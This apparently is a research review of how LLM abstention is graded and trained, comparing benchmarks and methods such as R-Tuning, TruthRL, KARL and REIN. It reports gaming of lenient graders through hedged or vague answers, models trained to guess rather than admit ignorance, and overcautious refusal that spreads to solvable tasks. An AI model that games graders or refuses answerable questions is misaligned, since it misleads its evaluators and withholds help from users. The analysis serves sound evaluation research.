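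The AA-Omniscience prompt states that admitting ignorance is better than giving a wrong answer, but not how much better. A model that is 40% sure should abstain under the actual penalty of 1 but answer under the proposed penalty of 0.5, so it can't work out from the prompt whether to answer. Its score therefore depends partly on how it interprets the instruction.

Even with open rubrics, a leaderboard that averages scores over several stated penalties still builds in a choice about how much a wrong answer counts relative to "I don't know", because someone has to set the weights in that average. Publishing accuracy and error rate separately at each stated penalty would avoid this. It would also let outsiders check whether a model becomes more careful as the penalty rises, which Kalai and colleagues call behavioral calibration.

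### Hedged answers and lenient graders

All of these formulas require the grader to tell an abstention from an answer, but many replies fall in between. Kalai and colleagues concede that right, wrong and "I don't know" don't cover every reply. The grader still has to put each hedged or vague reply into one of these categories, and small differences in the rules for doing so change the scores.

SimpleQA's original grading instructions are much stricter about hedged names than hedged numbers. If a reply gives the correct goalscorer and adds a second, wrong one with "I am not totally sure", the grader marks it incorrect. But when the reference answer is 120,000, "100k" is incorrect while "around 100k" counts as not attempted, because it neither confirms nor contradicts the reference. A model can therefore lower its error rate by adding "around" to its numbers, without gaining knowledge or declining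 to answer.

SimpleQA Verified keeps that rule, but a reply that lists several candidates without settling on one now counts as not attempted, whereas the original counted it as incorrect. Haas and colleagues want to make sure that a model gains nothing by listing guesses in the hope that one is right. This works when the score is accuracy, but under a score that penalizes errors, an uncommitted list is now safer than a single guess. The AA-Omniscience grader similarly counts a statement of ignorance followed by two possible names as an abstention.

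Partial answers cause the same problem. For a question about the heating value of coke with the answer 24.8, the AA-Omniscience grader should count "25" as partially correct, which carries no penalty, while a precise but wrong figure loses a point. A model that is unsure of the exact figure can therefore safely hide its uncertainty by rounding. Yet the grader's instructions treat shortening a version number as an error, counting "1.5" as incorrect for software version 1.5.0 because it is incomplete.

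Automatic graders add their own mistakes. Wei and colleagues read 300 graded SimpleQA replies and disagreed with only two of the grades. To find difficult cases, Haas and colleagues had the grader mark each reply ten times, and it often gave inconsistent grades to soft refusals. One question asked how many years a character in the television series *Severance* had worked in his department. The reference answer was seven, and the reply said that the show never gives an exact number. If a grader accepts this as an abstention, it counts a false claim about the show as an admission of not knowing. Because the team chose the replies whose grades varied most, their examples don't show how common such cases are.

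TruthfulQA's separate score for informativeness should catch evasive answers, and its human judges gave "Voodoo dolls have many uses" only 0.2 for informativeness. Because human judging is expensive, Lin and colleagues also trained versions of GPT-3 to imitate it. The version that judged truth agreed with people on 90–96% of answers from models it had not seen in training. However, Lin and colleagues report that automatic judging was strongly biased toward calling longer answers informative. A long, vague answer could therefore pass as both truthful and informative.

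A lenient grader can do more damage in training than in testing. If wrong answers lose a point and vague ones are graded as abstentions, which lose nothing, a model can raise its reward by becoming vaguer. It would then be graded as making fewer errors and abstaining more, but users would get more answers like "around 100k".

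## How is a model trained to abstain, and which answers does it then withhold?

It is easy to get a model to say "I don't know", but harder to get it to say so on the questions it would otherwise get wrong. Researchers first tried to do this by rewriting the answers a model learns from, and later by changing the reward.

### Rewriting the answer key

If every example in supervised fine-tuning contains a definite answer, the model practices giving definite answers even to questions it knows nothing about. In *R-Tuning*, Zhang, Diao and colleagues (2023) instead had the model answer each training question once and adjusted the examples according to whether its answer matched the reference answer. In the main version of their method, they kept every reference answer and added "I am sure" if the model had been right and "I am unsure" if it had been wrong. In a variant, they replaced the reference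 answer with one of 16 phrases, such as "It is not known", if the model had been wrong. Only the variant teaches a model to withhold answers, and in later studies "R-Tuning" usually refers to something like it.

The team checked which answers the variant withheld by looking at how the model had answered the same questions before this training. One test used ParaRel, a set of short factual questions such as which country a politician is a citizen of. After training, LLaMA-13B, an early open model from Meta, answered 44% of these questions. Before training, it had answered 41.5% of all the questions correctly, but 78.5% of the ones it would later choose to answer. So it had known only about one in eight of the answers it later withheld, compared with about two in five if it had refused at random.

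Fine-tuning taught OpenLLaMA-3B, a much weaker model with little knowledge to draw on, to refuse questions but not which ones to refuse. On MMLU, a multiple-choice exam, it got 21% of questions right before fine-tuning, below the 25% expected from guessing among four options. After fine-tuning it answered only 6% of the questions, and the original model had got just 18% of those right.

Even on ParaRel, the method lost many right answers. When the researchers fine-tuned LLaMA-13B on all the original answers, it got 66.5% of the questions right and 33.5% wrong. The variant got about 38% right and 6% wrong, so it gave up roughly one right answer for every wrong one it avoided. Ordinary fine-tuning would have taught the model to answer many of the questions that the variant taught it to refuse. The model's knowledge changes during fine-tuning, but the label on the question remains "I don't know",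 which *Utilize the Flow before Stepping into the Same River Twice* (2024) identifies as one of two causes of excessive refusal. The other is that questions the model represents similarly can have opposite labels, so a model that learns to refuse one also refuses the other.

The stock phrases were also a problem. When asked where Hippolyte Le Bas died, a trained model replied that it was impossible to know, but he died in Paris. A grader would count that reply as an abstention, although it is a false statement about the world rather than a statement about the limits of the model's knowledge.

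### A reward with three values

Reinforcement learning doesn't need anyone to decide in advance which questions a model can answer. In *TruthRL* (Wei, Yang and colleagues, 2025), a team mostly at Meta scored each reply as the model produced it, using the ternary reward of +1, 0 or −1. For comparison, they trained other models with a binary reward of +1 for a right answer and −1 for everything else.

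The training algorithm was group relative policy optimization, or GRPO. For each question, the model produces a group of replies, and the algorithm scores each one against the others. If reply $i$ earns the reward $r_i$, its advantage is

$$\hat A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean of the group's rewards}}{\text{standard deviation of the group's rewards}}.$$

Training makes replies with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely, while a small penalty limits how far the model moves from its starting point. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains that only a reply's value relative to the other replies to the same question matters, so GRPO often samples far more replies per question than other methods do.

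The table works through three invented groups of four replies.

| Replies in the group | Abstention, binary | Wrong answer, binary | Abstention, ternary | Wrong answer, ternary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 right, 1 abstention | −1.73 | – | −1.73 | – |
| 1 right, 1 abstention, 2 wrong | −0.58 | −0.58 | +0.30 | −0.90 |
| 1 abstention, 3 wrong | 0 | 0 | +1.73 | −0.58 |

Under the binary reward, an abstention and a wrong answer in the same group always have the same advantage. In the last group, all four replies earn −1, so every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the question. When a group contains a right answer, the binary reward discourages abstentions as much as errors. Over many questions, this trains the model to stop abstaining.

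The ternary reward separates the two. With $n_c$ right answers and $n_w$ wrong ones among $G$ replies, the mean reward is $(n_c-n_w)/G$. An abstention earns 0, so its advantage is positive exactly when the group contains more wrong answers than right ones. *TIAR* (Pan, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) derives the same 50% confidence threshold for this reward. Because the advantage depends on the model's current answers, abstaining on a question soon loses its advantage if the model starts getting that question right during training, whereas a relabeled example would keep training the model to refuse.

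The algorithm can only reinforce abstentions that the model produces. Wei, Yang and colleagues therefore told the model in the prompt to answer "I don't know" if it was uncertain, and it did so fairly often even before training. In *KARL*, Gao, Huang and colleagues (2026) first trained a model purely on a binary reward, which eliminated its abstentions. When they switched to a reward that favored abstaining on questions the model could not answer, it still never abstained, because its samples contained no abstentions to reward. Groups made up only of errors and abstentions can cause the opposite failure and make a model refuse everything.

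During training, the reward depends on whether each answer was right. At test time the model gets no reward, so it must base its decision to answer or refuse on some signal it can detect in the question or in its own processing. If it could detect no useful signal, its best policy would be to answer every question if more than half its answers would be right, and to refuse every question if fewer than half would be. A model that answers only some questions has therefore probably learned to use such a signal, although training can also stop before the model reaches the best policy.

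### What TruthRL did to right and wrong answers

Wei, Yang and colleagues trained two small open models, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, on CRAG, a benchmark of factual questions. They tested the models on CRAG and on three benchmarks not used in training: NaturalQuestions, which has simple factual questions, and HotpotQA and MuSiQue, whose questions require combining several facts. The models answered from memory in one setup and also received documents from a search in the other, with up to 50 web pages per question for CRAG and Wikipedia text for the other benchmarks. A larger model, Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, judged the answers against reference answers.

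According to Pan and colleagues, the CRAG training set contains 656 questions. That is far too few to teach a model much of what the other three benchmarks ask about, so newly learned facts are unlikely to explain any large change in its answers from memory.

The team's main score is accuracy minus error rate. The next table instead gives the average shares of right and wrong answers from memory across the four benchmarks, and the coverage and risk calculated from them. The last column shows the share of right answers that would remain if the untrained model withheld answers at random until it reached the same coverage.

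| Model and training | Right | Wrong | Coverage | Risk | Right after random withholding |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, untrained | 32.1% | 53.1% | 85% | 62% | – |
| Llama, binary reward | 36.7% | 63.3% | 100% | 63% | – |
| Llama, R-Tuning | 19.9% | 33.5% | 53% | 63% | 20.1% |
| Llama, TruthRL | 31.0% | 20.5% | 52% | 40% | 19.4% |
| Qwen, untrained | 22.7% | 61.4% | 84% | 73% | – |
| Qwen, binary reward | 28.6% | 70.6% | 99% | 71% | – |
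| Qwen, R-Tuning | 9.8% | 11.3% | 21% | 54% | 5.7% |
| Qwen, TruthRL | 18.6% | 12.9% | 32% | 41% | 8.5% |

Random withholding can't explain the TruthRL rows. Llama now answered barely half of the questions, yet its right answers fell by only 1.1 percentage points, while its wrong answers fell by 32.6. Random withholding would have lowered its right answers by nearly 13 points. Qwen lost more right answers, 4.1 points or almost a fifth of those it had, but it still kept more than twice as many as random withholding would have left.

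R-Tuning looks very different, especially on Llama. It answered about as many questions as TruthRL did, but its risk was the same as the untrained model's, and its right answers almost exactly match random withholding. (This version differs from the 2023 recipe. The TruthRL team sampled 256 answers to each training question and relabeled the question "I don't know" only if none of them was right. A question that the model got right once in 256 tries therefore kept its definite answer, though a model with those odds should clearly abstain.)

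R-Tuning most likely made the model's answers worse but chose its refusals somewhat better than chance, and the two effects happened to cancel out. When the team fine-tuned Llama on the ordinary reference answers, it answered every question and got only 24.8% right, so this kind of fine-tuning seems to damage the answers. If R-Tuning did similar damage, random refusals would have left only about 13% right, well below the 19.9% it achieved.

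With documents, TruthRL also raised Llama's right answers from 37.7% to 44.4% of all questions, even as its coverage fell from 92% to 63% and its risk from 59% to 30%. The untrained model had abstained on about 8% of the questions, and answering those at its usual accuracy would have brought its right answers to only about 41%. A plausible reason for the gain is that Llama learned to use the documents better, since the binary reward raised its right answers further, to 52.2%. Qwen's right answers slipped from 38.6% to 37.6%, while its wrong answers fell from 46.5% to 14.6%.

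The main result in the 2025 abstract, a 28.9% reduction in hallucinations, comes from Llama with documents. It is the difference in percentage points between TruthRL and the binary-reward model, which almost never abstains. The reduction is 35.3 points relative to the untrained Llama.

Larger models changed less. On the same benchmarks, TruthRL reduced the average error rate of Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct from 28.6% to 21.0%, while its rate of correct answers stayed at about 51%.

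The team also tested whether labels made before training would improve the ternary reward. They gave a reward of +1 for abstaining on questions that the untrained model had never answered correctly. With documents, Llama's average error rate hardly changed, and its correct answers fell from 44.4% to about 42%. Wei, Yang and colleagues attribute this to the fixed labels, which don't reflect what the model learns as it trains. Training on fixed pairs of better and worse replies helped abstention even less, and left the error rate at 51.1%, compared with 54.1% for the untrained model and 18.8% for TruthRL.

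### Which questions the refusals fall on

The averages show that the refusals were not random, but not what kinds of questions they covered. To find out, the researchers gave Llama the search documents and tested it on the CRAG questions that almost no method answered correctly. The models trained by ordinary fine-tuning or with the binary reward gave wrong answers to nearly all of these questions. The model trained with TruthRL abstained on 84.5% and answered the other 15.5% wrongly.

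TruthRL abstained on 84.5% of the hard questions and 24% of the full CRAG test with documents, but comparing these rates exaggerates how concentrated its refusals were. Its abstentions and wrong answers account for all the hard questions, so that subset contains none it got right. A fairer comparison is with all the CRAG questions it failed to get right, and it abstained on about 55% of those. Its refusals were still concentrated on the hard questions. The documents may also have made deciding when to abstain easier, because a model can detect that a page lacks the answer without being able to judge the limits of its memory.

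Another test used comparison questions from CRAG, of the form "Which is larger, A or B?", which tempt a model to guess because they supply the possible answers. The error rate fell from 39.8% to 16.5%, which Wei, Yang and colleagues present as robustness to questions that bait hallucinations. Right answers rose from about 49% to 69%, an increase equal to more than four fifths of the drop in errors, while abstentions rose only from 10.7% to 14.6%. The percentages imply a set of only about 100 questions, so the exact proportions are uncertain, but the main effect in this case was clearly better answering.

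GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, tests whether the habit of refusing spreads to a subject that the training did not cover.

| Training | Right | Wrong | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 83.0% | 16.3% | 0.7% |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 16.3% | 83.7% | 0% |
| R-Tuning | 2.4% | 6.4% | 91.3% |
| TruthRL | 84.6% | 12.7% | 2.7% |

R-Tuning produced the lowest error rate here and by far the least useful model. It refused 91.3% of the problems and was right on only about 27% of those it answered. If the untrained model had refused the same number of problems at random, it would have been right on about 84% of the rest. Again, the choice of refusals only partly explains the low accuracy, because the fine-tuning itself also made the answers worse. Ordinary fine-tuning on CRAG answers reduced the model's accuracy in mathematics to 16.3%, and 27% is a modest improvement on that.

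TruthRL hardly changed the model's behavior in mathematics. The trained model refused nearly half of the CRAG questions when it had no documents, but fewer than 3% of the mathematics problems, most of which it could solve. A blanket tendency to say "I don't know" would have made it refuse more of them. This doesn't show that the model judges each of its answers, however, because it could simply recognize that a school mathematics problem is a different kind of question from an obscure factual one.

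### Changing the value of an abstention

Wei, Yang and colleagues also trained Llama with three rewards for abstaining, while keeping the reward at +1 for a right answer and −1 for a wrong one. An answer with probability $p$ of being right has an expected reward of $2p-1$. If the reward for abstaining is $a$, answering has the higher expected reward only when $p$ is above a confidence threshold of $(1+a)/2$. These are the results on CRAG with documents.

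| Reward for abstaining | Threshold | Right | Wrong | Abstained | Risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 25% | 57.7% | 26.9% | 15.4% | 32% |
| 0 | 50% | 56.6% | 19.4% | 24.0% | 26% |
| +0.5 | 75% | 50.5% | 15.8% | 33.7% | 24% |

Raising the reward for abstaining from −0.5 to 0 removed about seven wrong answers for every right one. Raising it again to +0.5 removed 6.1 points of right answers and 3.6 points of wrong ones. This was only slightly better than refusing at random, which would have removed about 7.2 points of right answers and 2.5 of wrong ones.

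The second exchange is consistent with good self-knowledge. When the threshold rises from 50% to 75%, a model should start to withhold answers with between a 50% and a 75% chance of being right. About 63% of the answers that disappeared were right, as one would expect if the model judged its chances well. The first exchange fits this explanation less well, because the answers it removed should have been right between 25% and 50% of the time, but only about 13% were. The model trained with a reward of −0.5 was therefore still giving many answers that it should already have withheld. Each row comes from a separate training run, so differences in the answers themselves could account for some of this.

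The team concludes that a reward of 0 for abstaining strikes the best balance. That reward does give the best result on their main score, but on that score an abstention also earns 0 points. If an abstention earned half a point, the model trained with a reward of +0.5 would come first, with about 51.6 points to 49.2.

The choice of grader mattered even more than the reward. When the researchers replaced the language model that judged answers during training with a simple rule-based checker, the error rate on CRAG fell to 3.6%, far below that of any model in the table. But the trained model refused about 96% of the questions and got none of the rest right. The checker probably rejected right answers in unexpected wording, which would have taught the model to abstain even when it knew the answer.

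### Did the model's self-knowledge grow?

The 2025 TruthRL abstract attributes the improvement to "enhancing the capability of LLMs to recognize their knowledge boundary". The results when the model answers from memory are strong evidence that TruthRL does more than make it answer less. But the model may already have had the signal it now acts on before training.

Some of the team's own evidence suggests that it did. Before any training, they sampled several replies from Llama to each CRAG question and took the majority reply. As the number of samples grew, the model made fewer errors, got more questions right and abstained more. Wrong answers often differ from one sample to the next, while all abstentions count as the same reply, so an abstention can win the vote when the model has no settled answer. The untrained model's replies therefore already contained information about which of its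 answers were unreliable, and taking only one reply left some of that information unused.

TruthRL may have taught the model to use that information without taking a vote. This would support the incentive diagnosis, but the model would not have gained a new ability to tell right answers from wrong ones. Ordinary fine-tuning and the binary reward instead almost eliminated abstention, even with majority voting.

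Comparing TruthRL with the binary-reward model gives a rough estimate of how well TruthRL chooses which answers to withhold. The binary-reward model went through similar training but answered everything, so its results approximate what TruthRL would have achieved without abstaining. When answering CRAG questions from memory, TruthRL's Llama gave 90% as many right answers as the binary-reward model and 28% as many wrong ones, which corresponds to an AUROC of about 0.81. On the benchmarks it had not trained on, its AUROC was about 0.76 for HotpotQA, 0.67 for NaturalQuestions and 0.65 for MuSiQue. Qwen also did best on CRAG, at about 0.79, and worst on MuSiQue, at about 0.61.

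These AUROC values lie within or below the range of 0.70 to 0.85 that Yona and colleagues found for confidence signals on factual questions, so an ordinary signal could account for them. Training may still have improved the signal, because a plain decision to answer or refuse gives a lower AUROC than a graded confidence score based on the same information, and the two trained models may not have had equally good answers. The decline outside CRAG suggests that some of what the model learned was specific to the kind of question it trained on. On MuSiQue, TruthRL's Llama still answered 24% of the questions from memory and got two thirds of those wrong, so it would have scored higher under its training reward by refusing them all.

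Wei, Yang and colleagues also sorted Llama's replies by the model's confidence in them. Before training, many replies were wrong at every level of confidence. Afterward, the model was more confident overall, and far fewer of its confident replies were wrong. This could reflect better self-knowledge. But the same pattern would appear if the model already had signs that some answers were wrong and began to withhold them, since withheld answers aren't counted.

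The later version of the paper, from 2026, goes too far in saying that TruthRL enables models to abstain only when they genuinely lack knowledge. Zhang, Wang and colleagues trained three models with the same reward and attribute most of its advantage over a good confidence threshold to better answers. They also checked how the starting models had done on the questions that the trained models declined to answer. On average, the starting models had got about 84% of these questions wrong, so roughly one refusal in six fell on a question that the model had answered correctly before training.

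## Do other training experiments agree?

TruthRL is only one training method, and its main results come from two small models trained on 656 questions. Other teams have since run similar experiments with different rewards, models and training data. Several also report how a comparable model performs when it answers every question, so readers can distinguish improvements in the answers from improvements in choosing which questions to refuse.

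### Full credit for admitting ignorance

In *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills*, Chen, Asai and colleagues (2025) trained two Qwen3 models on ordinary user requests to chatbots. A larger model compared each reply with web pages the team had collected in advance. Their "binary retrieval-augmented reward" was 1 if nothing in the reply contradicted the pages and 0 otherwise. "I don't know" contradicts nothing, so it earned as much as a right answer.

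On its own, this reward favors refusing everything, as a ranking by error rate does. The penalty for moving away from the starting model prevents that. When the team set the penalty too low, the model learned to give very short, uninformative replies.

The next table gives results for Qwen3-8B on PopQA, a set of short factual questions, and GPQA, a multiple-choice science test. The prompt invited the model to say "I don't know" both before and after training.

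| Test | Right | Wrong | Coverage | Risk | Right after random withholding |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PopQA, before | 20.4% | 71.2% | 92% | 78% | – |
| PopQA, after | 18.0% | 26.8% | 45% | 60% | 10.0% |
| GPQA, before | 48.8% | 50.0% | 99% | 51% | – |
| GPQA, after | 44.2% | 28.3% | 73% | 39% | 35.8% |

The abstract reports 44.4% and 21.7% fewer incorrect answers, but these are percentage points. The relative reductions are larger, at 62% and 43%.

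Chen and colleagues also made the models answer every question. The trained model got 20.6% right on PopQA and 48.8% on GPQA, almost exactly its scores before training. Its answers had not improved, so the whole drop in errors came from withholding answers. The lack of a large decline is partly by design, because the team would have stopped training if either score had fallen by more than a tenth. The scores when forced to answer imply that the model would have got only about 5% of the declined PopQA questions right, compared with 40% of those it chose to answer.

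The team credits improved "uncertainty calibration". A model that had merely begun to act on its existing confidence could produce the same figures, though.

The same selectivity appeared in longer texts. When the model wrote short biographies, the average number of factual claims fell from 30.0 to 13.6, but the average number of correct claims fell only from 8.8 to 8.6.

### How the size of the reward moves the balance

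Jha, Mahajan and colleagues (2026), in *Rewarding Intellectual Humility*, kept the reward at +1 for a right answer and −1 for a wrong one, and varied the reward for abstaining. They trained Qwen-3-4B and IBM's Granite-3.3-2B on MedMCQA, a set of four-option medical entrance exam questions, with "I Don't Know" added as a fifth option.

| Reward for abstaining | Threshold | Qwen right | Qwen wrong | Qwen risk | Granite right | Granite wrong | Granite risk |
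|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | – | 65.4% | 27.3% | 29% | 44.8% | 48.6% | 52% |
| −0.5 | 25% | 60.6% | 39.3% | 39% | 49.1% | 50.8% | 51% |
| −0.25 | 37.5% | 60.0% | 33.3% | 36% | 46.4% | 46.4% | 50% |
| 0 | 50% | 55.7% | 27.0% | 33% | 15.0% | 6.0% | 29% |
| +0.3 | 65% | 48.0% | 10.3% | 18% | 0% | 0% | – |

At an abstention reward of −0.5, neither model abstained, which makes sense because a blind guess among four options has a 25% chance of being right. As the reward rose, Qwen's right answers fell by 12.6 points and its wrong answers by 29 points, so its refusals were far from random. Granite was right less than half the time, so at a reward of 0 it would score higher by refusing every question than by answering every question. It refused 78% of questions at that reward and all of them at +0.3.

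Training did not always help. With a reward of 0, Qwen's share of right answers was about ten percentage points lower than the untrained model's, and its share of wrong answers was the same. The test had only about 100 questions, so a difference of a few points means little.

On MATH, a set of competition problems, training cut Granite's error rate from 54% to 34%. The trained model never abstained, so the whole improvement came from more correct answers. The reward for abstaining was −0.25, and the untrained model had almost never abstained, so training had almost no abstentions to reinforce.

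To make the model abstain, Jha and colleagues first fine-tuned it on answers after replacing a random 30% of them with "I don't know". After reinforcement learning, it got 35% of the problems right and 26% wrong. Its risk, the share of attempted answers that were wrong, was therefore 43%, higher than the 34% of the version that answered everything. The team describes the result as halving the errors for a loss of about ten points of accuracy, which is true relative to the untrained model.

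### Rewarding abstention only when the model never succeeds

Two teams made the reward for abstaining depend on whether the model can sometimes answer the question. During training, the model produces $K$ replies to each question. Abstentions lose points if at least one reply is right and gain points if none is. Both teams call the line between these two kinds of question the model's knowledge boundary.

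The boundary depends on luck as well as knowledge. If each reply is an attempt with probability $p$ of being right, the chance that the whole group fails is

$$(1-p)^K.$$

| Chance of a right answer | All 4 fail | All 8 fail | All 16 fail | All 64 fail |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 81% | 66% | 44% | 4% |
| 10% | 66% | 43% | 19% | 0.1% |
| 30% | 24% | 6% | 0.3% | ~0% |

A group without a right answer therefore doesn't prove that the model lacks the knowledge. In *REIN*, Huang, Yu and colleagues (2026) calculate that after eight failures, the chance of a right answer could still be as high as 31%, at 95% confidence. The limit falls to 17% after 16 failures and to under 5% after 64.

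More samples make the estimate more precise but a worse guide to when a model should abstain. The estimate measures whether the model can ever answer correctly, but a user needs to know whether a given answer is probably right. With 16 samples, a question that the model gets right one time in ten usually counts as known, even though nine in ten of its answers would be false.

Gao and colleagues' method, KARL, gives +1 for a right answer and −1 for a wrong one. An abstention earns +1 if every other reply in the group is wrong and −1 otherwise. If the other replies are all attempts, abstaining has the higher expected reward only when $p < (1-p)^{K-1}$, where $p$ is the chance that an attempt is right and $K$ is the group size. If we ignore how GRPO rescales rewards within a group, the confidence threshold for answering is about 32% for groups of four, 20% for groups of eight and 13% for groups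 of 16. The ternary reward's threshold is 50%, so a model trained with KARL should answer more questions.

It did. The team trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on 19,200 questions from NaturalQuestions, in groups of eight, and also tested it on biomedical questions from BioASQ.

| Test | Training | Right | Wrong | Coverage | Risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NaturalQuestions | None | 38.7% | 55.3% | 94% | 59% |
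| | Correctness only | 56.3% | 43.7% | 100% | 44% |
| | Ternary reward | 34.9% | 11.5% | 46% | 25% |
| | KARL | 42.7% | 16.7% | 59% | 28% |
| BioASQ | None | 55.8% | 43.9% | 100% | 44% |
| | Correctness only | 66.0% | 34.0% | 100% | 34% |
| | Ternary reward | 39.0% | 4.0% | 43% | 9% |
| | KARL | 57.7% | 9.5% | 67% | 14% |

On NaturalQuestions, KARL reduced errors and raised accuracy by four points, a result Gao and colleagues emphasize, but a reward for correctness alone raised accuracy by nearly 18 points. KARL produced almost a quarter fewer right answers than the model trained only for correctness, and the ternary reward produced over a third fewer.

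KARL answered more questions than the ternary model, and 60% of the additional answers were right on NaturalQuestions and 77% on BioASQ. The ternary model was too cautious, since it should have given many of these answers under its own 50% threshold.

Raising the group size from four to eight increased KARL's coverage from about 44% to 59%, and going to 16 changed little. The difficulty of the training questions mattered even more. After training only on questions it already got right about 90% of the time, Llama abstained on 0.5% of the test and got 51% wrong, because groups without a right answer were rare.

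REIN uses groups of 16 and also trains the model to write a short "reflection" on its draft answer before its final answer. A right answer earns 8 points for correctness and 4 from the boundary rule, while an abstention gains or loses 4. If a wrong answer earns nothing, then by the same reasoning the threshold is about 4%, so the model should refuse only questions it would almost always get wrong.

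The results fit that prediction. Huang and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on GSM8K alone and compared it with a version that had the same reflection training but no reward for abstaining. The version without the reward answered every question. Besides GSM8K, they tested on MATH, StrategyQA (yes-or-no questions that take several steps of reasoning) and ARC-Challenge (multiple-choice school science).

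| Test | Right, without and with abstention | Wrong, without and with abstention | Coverage with abstention | Risk with abstention |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 85.2% → 85.0% | 14.8% → 8.8% | 94% | 9% |
| MATH | 51.2% → 50.9% | 48.8% → 32.6% | 84% | 39% |
| StrategyQA | 70.3% → 69.2% | 29.7% → 21.6% | 91% | 24% |
| ARC-Challenge | 82.1% → 80.9% | 17.9% → 12.6% | 94% | 13% |

The model withheld almost none of its right answers, but it still gave most of its wrong ones. Across the four tests, 33 of the 243 readable drafts it withheld were right, or about one in seven.

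According to the abstract, REIN reduced a "hallucination proxy", the share of wrong drafts that the model endorses when it reflects, by 58–72%. This proxy can fall without the user seeing fewer false answers. On GSM8K, reflection training alone lowered it from 28% to 19%, while wrong answers fell only from 15.2% to 14.8%.

In this study, increasing the group size from four samples to 16 lowered coverage slightly, from 95.8% to 93.8% on GSM8K. Coverage was expected to rise, because larger groups should reward abstention less often, so the formula leaves out something about how training unfolds.

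Pan and colleagues' method, TIAR, uses the success rate among attempted replies, $\hat p$, rather than whether any reply is right. It keeps the ternary reward and adds $1-2\hat p$ to the advantage of an abstention, which ranges from 1 if every attempt fails to -1 if every attempt succeeds. Pan and colleagues argue that the ternary reward treats all questions as equally difficult. However, the added term is positive exactly when the ternary reward already favors abstaining and negative when it already favors answering. It therefore strengthens the existing incentive in each case but leaves the 50% threshold unchanged.

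The gains were correspondingly small. In a single training run with Llama, TIAR beat the plain ternary reward on 17 of 31 datasets, but its average accuracy was 72.6%, against 72.7% for the plain reward. A weaker version of the adjustment did worse than both the full adjustment and no adjustment, which suggests that chance differences between runs are large.

### What happens when training rewards only correctness

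If incentives drive guessing, rewarding only right answers should suppress abstention. It did in TruthRL's binary-reward models, and so it did in those of Gao and colleagues. Before such training, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct abstained on 32.5% of the questions in NaturalQuestions. Afterward, it never abstained on that dataset or three others. Its right answers on NaturalQuestions rose from 23.0% to 37.0%, and its wrong answers rose from 44.5% to 63.0%.

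In *AbstentionBench*, Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) looked for the same effect in existing models. Their benchmark has over 35,000 questions that no one could properly answer as asked, for example because a key fact is missing or the question assumes something false. One question asks how much prednisone to give a dog if the dose is 5 mg per kilogram, but doesn't give the dog's weight. They mainly measure how often a model abstains on these questions.

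Two models trained for step-by-step reasoning, DeepSeek R1 Distill Llama 70B and s1.1 32B, abstained 24% less on average than the general-purpose models they were built from. They were worse at abstaining even on mathematics and science questions, often because they invented information missing from the question.

That figure is weaker evidence about rewards than it looks, because developers trained both models to imitate worked solutions, without reinforcement learning. Tülu 3, a family of open models published at each stage of training, offers a more direct test. Supervised fine-tuning and then training on human preferences mostly increased abstention, though fine-tuning sharply reduced it when a question lacked necessary context. The last stage, reinforcement learning that rewarded output that could be checked as correct, reduced abstention, as the incentive diagnosis predicts. However,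 no parallel version of Tülu received the same training with a reward for abstaining.

Kirichenko and colleagues found more expressions of uncertainty in the reasoning models' written reasoning than in their final answers, which were often definite, so the models had not simply stopped detecting problems. Letting s1.1 reason for longer raised its accuracy, but it abstained no more often, and sometimes less. A system prompt describing when to abstain helped both kinds of model.

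*AbstentionOPSD* (2026) supports the idea that models already have some of the ability they need. It trained Qwen3 models for ten steps on a single problem with a missing premise, teaching each model to match its own behavior when told to abstain. Performance improved across seven benchmarks. One problem is too little to teach a model to spot many kinds of flawed question, so the training probably made it more willing to act on flaws it could already detect. However, noticing that a question lacks a number is a different skill from recognizing a false memory, and may well be easier.

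Newer reasoning models still show the problem. *Rewarding Efficient Reasoning Improves Abstention on Underspecified Tasks in Reasoning Models* (2026) found that seven of them tended to do worse at abstaining than at answering, by a wider margin than their general-purpose counterparts. *Abstain-R1* (2026) found that stronger reasoning models were not consistently better on unanswerable questions. When Pan and colleagues tested commercial models from late 2025 on arithmetic problems with missing information, GPT-5.2 abstained on 68% of the unanswerable ones, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 on 62%. They did not test versions of these models without reasoning training, so the results can't show whether that training caused the failures to abstain.

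### How many right answers do the models lose?

The best comparison is with a similarly trained model that answers everything. For the retrieval reward, this is the trained model itself when forced to answer. For MedMCQA, it is the version with a reward of −0.5, which never abstained. For KARL, it is the model trained on correctness only, and for REIN, it is the version with no reward for abstaining.

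| Training and test | Right answers lost | Wrong answers avoided | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retrieval reward, PopQA | 13% | 66% | 0.77 |
| Retrieval reward, GPQA | 10% | 45% | 0.68 |
| Abstention reward of +0.3, Qwen, MedMCQA | 21% | 74% | 0.76 |
| KARL, Llama, NaturalQuestions | 24% | 62% | 0.69 |
| KARL, Llama, BioASQ | 13% | 72% | 0.80 |
| REIN, Qwen, GSM8K | 0.2% | 41% | 0.70 |
| REIN, Qwen, MATH | 0.6% | 33% | 0.66 |

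All of these refusals are clearly better than random. The share of right answers lost ranges from almost nothing to a quarter, but the AUROC values vary much less. REIN loses few right answers mainly because it refuses few questions, and its AUROC is no higher than the others'. As with TruthRL, an ordinary confidence signal could explain these values.

The gains often carry over to new material. KARL's refusals were better targeted on biomedical questions than on the kind it had trained on, and the retrieval reward worked on short factual questions after training on open-ended requests. But REIN's refusals were less selective on StrategyQA and ARC-Challenge (AUROC about 0.63 on both) than on GSM8K.

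Excessive caution can also carry over to other tasks. After Gao and colleagues trained Llama on NaturalQuestions with the ternary reward, it refused 28% of the tasks in BIG-Bench Hard, a varied set of reasoning problems, and its share of correct answers there fell from 64.3% to 53.4%.

The retrieval-reward, KARL and REIN studies report enough to distinguish better answers from better refusals. The MedMCQA study does too, but its test is very small. TIAR and AbstentionBench mainly measure abstention on unanswerable questions, which doesn't show coverage or how many right answers were lost. TIAR's results also omit the untrained model, so they don't show how much any of the training changed the model.

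## At the same coverage, does a model trained to abstain choose better what to withhold?

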